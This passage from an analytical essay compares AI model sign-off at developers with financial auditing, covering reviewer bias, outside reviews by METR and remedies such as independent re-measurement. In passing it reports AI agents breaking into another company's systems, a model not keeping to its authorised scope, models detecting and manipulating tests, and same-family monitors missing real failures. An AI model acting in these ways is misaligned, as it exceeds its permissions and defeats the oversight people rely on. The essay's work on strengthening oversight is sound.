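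The standards for approval are also ambiguous. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control but does not fix in advance which test results would be enough. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". This leaves approvers about as much room for interpretation as the auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment, who read "reasonably estimated" to suit themselves.

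Those auditors could not rewrite the standard, but the two Anthropic executives who approve the Risk Report also propose changes to the policy, though the board must approve the changes after consulting the trust. The company clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. These changes may have been right, because people who write a threshold years ahead can easily choose a poor one. But someone who wanted to release a model could also persuade herself that the threshold was poor. It would help to know whether she proposed the change before or after learning which side of the old threshold the model fell on.

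The August report contains some evidence against a strong bias. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". People determined to reach the most comfortable answer would have kept the lower rating. But the change had little effect on the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

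This inference applies only to approvers who have a stake in the outcome. Approvers at a developer usually do, but some outside reviewers don't. The inference is also weaker than the one about anchoring, because the experiments found only borderline evidence that working for the client changes what professional auditors privately believe.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so the decision is evidence that people inside a developer can refuse approval.

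It is weaker evidence that the approvers judge without bias, because OpenAI's tests had produced an unwelcome result that was probably hard to interpret favorably. A better test would be to give the approvers a reassuring report on a model with a hidden fault.

OpenAI's incentives had also changed. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident like that after a release could have harmed OpenAI more than the delay. Auditors likewise became more conservative when their firm faced a high risk of harm. The refusal could have come from careful judgment, a new fear of the consequences, or both.

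We also can't tell from one refusal how often approvers say yes when they should say no, because companies announce the models they release but nobody has a list of which ones should have been held back.

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is even harder to interpret. The company kept using the model internally and, thezvi suggests, may have chosen not to sell it because it was specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Only the second reason would make the decision a refusal on safety grounds.

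### Pressure from colleagues, and from the AI

Reviewers feel relationship pressure only when someone's reaction matters to them. At an AI developer, that person is most likely a colleague. A junior researcher who doubts a test result may have to question the head of the team that built the model, and may hold back, as most of the students in Bennett and Hatfield's experiment did with an older controller.

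Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy, and promises to protect complainants from retaliation. These measures should help someone who has found a problem and fears the response, but they help less if that person never asks the question that would have revealed the problem.

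A launch can put pressure on a reviewer even if nobody makes a demand. When a client had already announced its earnings, auditors with an ordinary audit committee were less likely to require a correction. A Risk Report mostly covers models that are already in use, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault is asking the company to reverse a decision rather than postpone one. Developers could avoid some of this pressure by finishing the review before they announce a date or give the model to staff. Whether the audit finding applies to AI reviewers depends on their colleagues and on timing, and the evidence on announced earnings was modest.

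Reviewers may have less reason to soften a finding to spare the AI system itself than to spare a colleague. The system can't damage their careers, and they can ask it the same basic question repeatedly without worrying about wasting a busy manager's time. More of the students were willing to question the older controller by email than in person, so reviewers might question an AI system more freely than they would a colleague.

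Someone who has worked with the same AI assistant for a year could become attached to it, or feel that criticising its work reflects badly on her own. But the research on auditors' affinity for clients concerned people and companies with interests in common, so extending the result to software is a weak inference until someone tests it. Researchers could give some reviewers a flawed analysis from a familiar assistant and others the same analysis from an unfamiliar one, then compare what the reviewers privately conclude with what they report.

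### Reviewers from outside

The closest equivalent to an auditor is an outside organisation that reviews the developer's case. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work (METR, 2026).

In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found that the staff survey behind the claim was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating research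 in a key field.

METR could judge whether the conclusion was true separately from how good the argument was because it had other evidence, as an auditor does when she makes her own estimate. But some of that evidence, such as the model's public record after release, was not available at the time of the original approval.

METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Readers can therefore see what changed after the developer responded, whereas the file from an ordinary audit negotiation may not record such changes.

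A later review had less reassuring terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the METR reviewers made minor edits in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer may tone down the first draft to avoid a dispute. There is no sign that this happened here, but the published statement could not rule it out.

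Fee dependence applies only to outside evaluators who need the developer's money. Anthropic's policy discourages choosing teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which would still allow a team that earns most of its income from them. Its rules on external review don't specify who pays. Even an unpaid reviewer may depend on the developer for access to unreleased models and confidential documents. A reviewer who fears losing that access is in a somewhat similar position to an auditor who fears losing a client.

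The audit evidence on fees is limited, however. Without evidence from small organisations that depend on a few AI developers, the tiny correlation between non-audit fees and poorer reporting is a weak basis for estimating the effects of that dependence.

| Effect found in auditors | Condition that produced it | Is the condition present in AI sign-off? | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A prepared figure comes before the auditor's own estimate | Yes, if the approver reads the result first | Direct |
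| Keeping last year's answer | The earlier conclusion is in view | Yes, when a new assessment builds on earlier models | Direct |
| Checking the listed steps and missing what is absent | A finished argument supplies the list | Yes | Direct |
| Motivated reasoning | A stake in the answer and vague standards | Usually for a developer's staff, less often for outsiders | Conditional |
| Leniency after an announcement | The company has committed itself before the review ends | Sometimes, depending on the launch date | Conditional |
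| Giving way to colleagues | The reviewer cares how the preparer reacts | Often, depending on rank and reporting lines | Conditional |
| Giving way to an AI system | The reviewer has a comparable relationship with the AI | Unknown | Weak |
| Fee dependence | The reviewer needs the developer's payments | Only for some paid outside evaluators | Weak |

### How approvers differ from auditors

The comparison with auditors fits worst for the people who make the final decision. An auditor is an outsider giving an opinion on someone else's figures. A chief executive who approves a risk assessment by his own staff is more like the retailer's management approving its accounts before the auditor arrives. He probably has a greater stake than an auditor, but he also has more power to act on his doubts, because he can order another test or postpone a launch without negotiating with a client.

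Auditors also follow standards that other people wrote, and they must set materiality as a specific amount. AI developers have nothing as settled. In the failure-rate example, the reviewer had a rule to investigate gaps above 0.5 points. Without such a rule, seeing 0.2 percent could influence both the rate she expects and the gap she will tolerate. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, so two reviewers could agree on the word but mean very different probabilities.

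The third difference is more encouraging because a developer can often repeat a test easily. A separate team could run 1,000 new trials of the model in the example. The team should see about ten failures if the true rate is 1.0 percent and about two if it is 0.2 percent. If it investigates whenever it sees six or more, it will catch the higher rate about 93 percent of the time and raise a false alarm less than 2 percent of the time.

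Those numbers hold only if the team recognises failures. If the true failure rate is 1.0 percent but the AI system that grades the trials misses four failures out of five, it will report 0.2 percent. If the team repeats the test with the same grader, or another that misses the same failures, it will get about 0.2 percent again, and running a million trials would only make the wrong answer look more precise. Two copies of one model are likely to share far more blind spots than two accountants do.

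A person could find the problem by reading trials that the grader had passed. About 0.8 percent of these would be missed failures, so a sample of 500 would contain four on average and have a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. Checking only the trials that the grader had flagged would never reveal the failures it missed.

Anthropic's monitoring raises a version of this problem. Claude models do much of the checking of other Claude models, so a reviewer cannot treat each check as a separate opinion. According to thezvi, a second stage of the monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the real problems. Checks by the same family of models can still be useful. For example, Claude's review of the August report raised the concern that training might have made Anthropic's own safety tests less informative.

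A model may also behave differently during a test, whereas unpaid bills stay the same when an auditor counts them. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Repeating a test gives little protection if the model recognises it every time.

### Which audit remedies transfer?

Of the auditing practices, forming an expectation first is the easiest to apply to AI review. Before opening the report, the reviewer could receive a description of the tests and the results for earlier models. She would then write down the failure rate she expects, how far the reported rate could differ from it before she would investigate, and the kinds of failure she would look for. A developer can withhold its new results for a day more easily than an auditor can avoid seeing a client's figures. Forming an expectation first would not help much when the reviewer has only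 the developer's argument to work from, as in METR's October review.

Some simple changes to the review process should also carry over from auditing to AI approval. A reviewer who understands a test could list its weaknesses before learning whether the model passed. Someone else could assess the record of earlier models, so that it doesn't influence how she interprets the new evidence. Executives could withhold their view until she has recorded hers, although she would probably know about the planned launch. They would also have to avoid penalising her for sensible investigations that find nothing.

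Unannounced re-measurement, part of the Gujarat reform, may work better for AI than for financial estimates. An outside team could repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests with a different grader and have people read some of the trials that grader passed. This suits failure rates much better than broad claims about catastrophe, which nobody can measure by repeating tests.

Changing who selects and pays the reviewer is harder. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This resembles the role that American audit committees have had since 2002. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, and according to thezvi the trust had not requested a review of the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzed the policy earlier in the year, concluded that the Risk Reports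 make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Jurkovic and colleagues expect Anthropic's new arrangements to change the terms of METR's future work. Embedded evaluators could see raw results and form their own expectations, which should reduce anchoring. But they would also work beside the developer's staff every day, and auditors who felt more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections. Embedding also doesn't make evaluators independent if the developer still chooses them.

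Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. According to Forbes, it provides for an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A committee of directors from outside management could stop executives who want the launch from choosing the auditor, but the company would still pay the auditor unless the signatories set up a common fund.

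An arrangement closer to Gujarat's would assign reviewers at random and pay them from such a fund. It would need enough qualified reviewers to choose from, but Anthropic notes in its policy that no well-established organisations yet exist for this kind of work. If only two or three organisations could do it, a developer would soon know them all, and each would know that it would review the same developer again.
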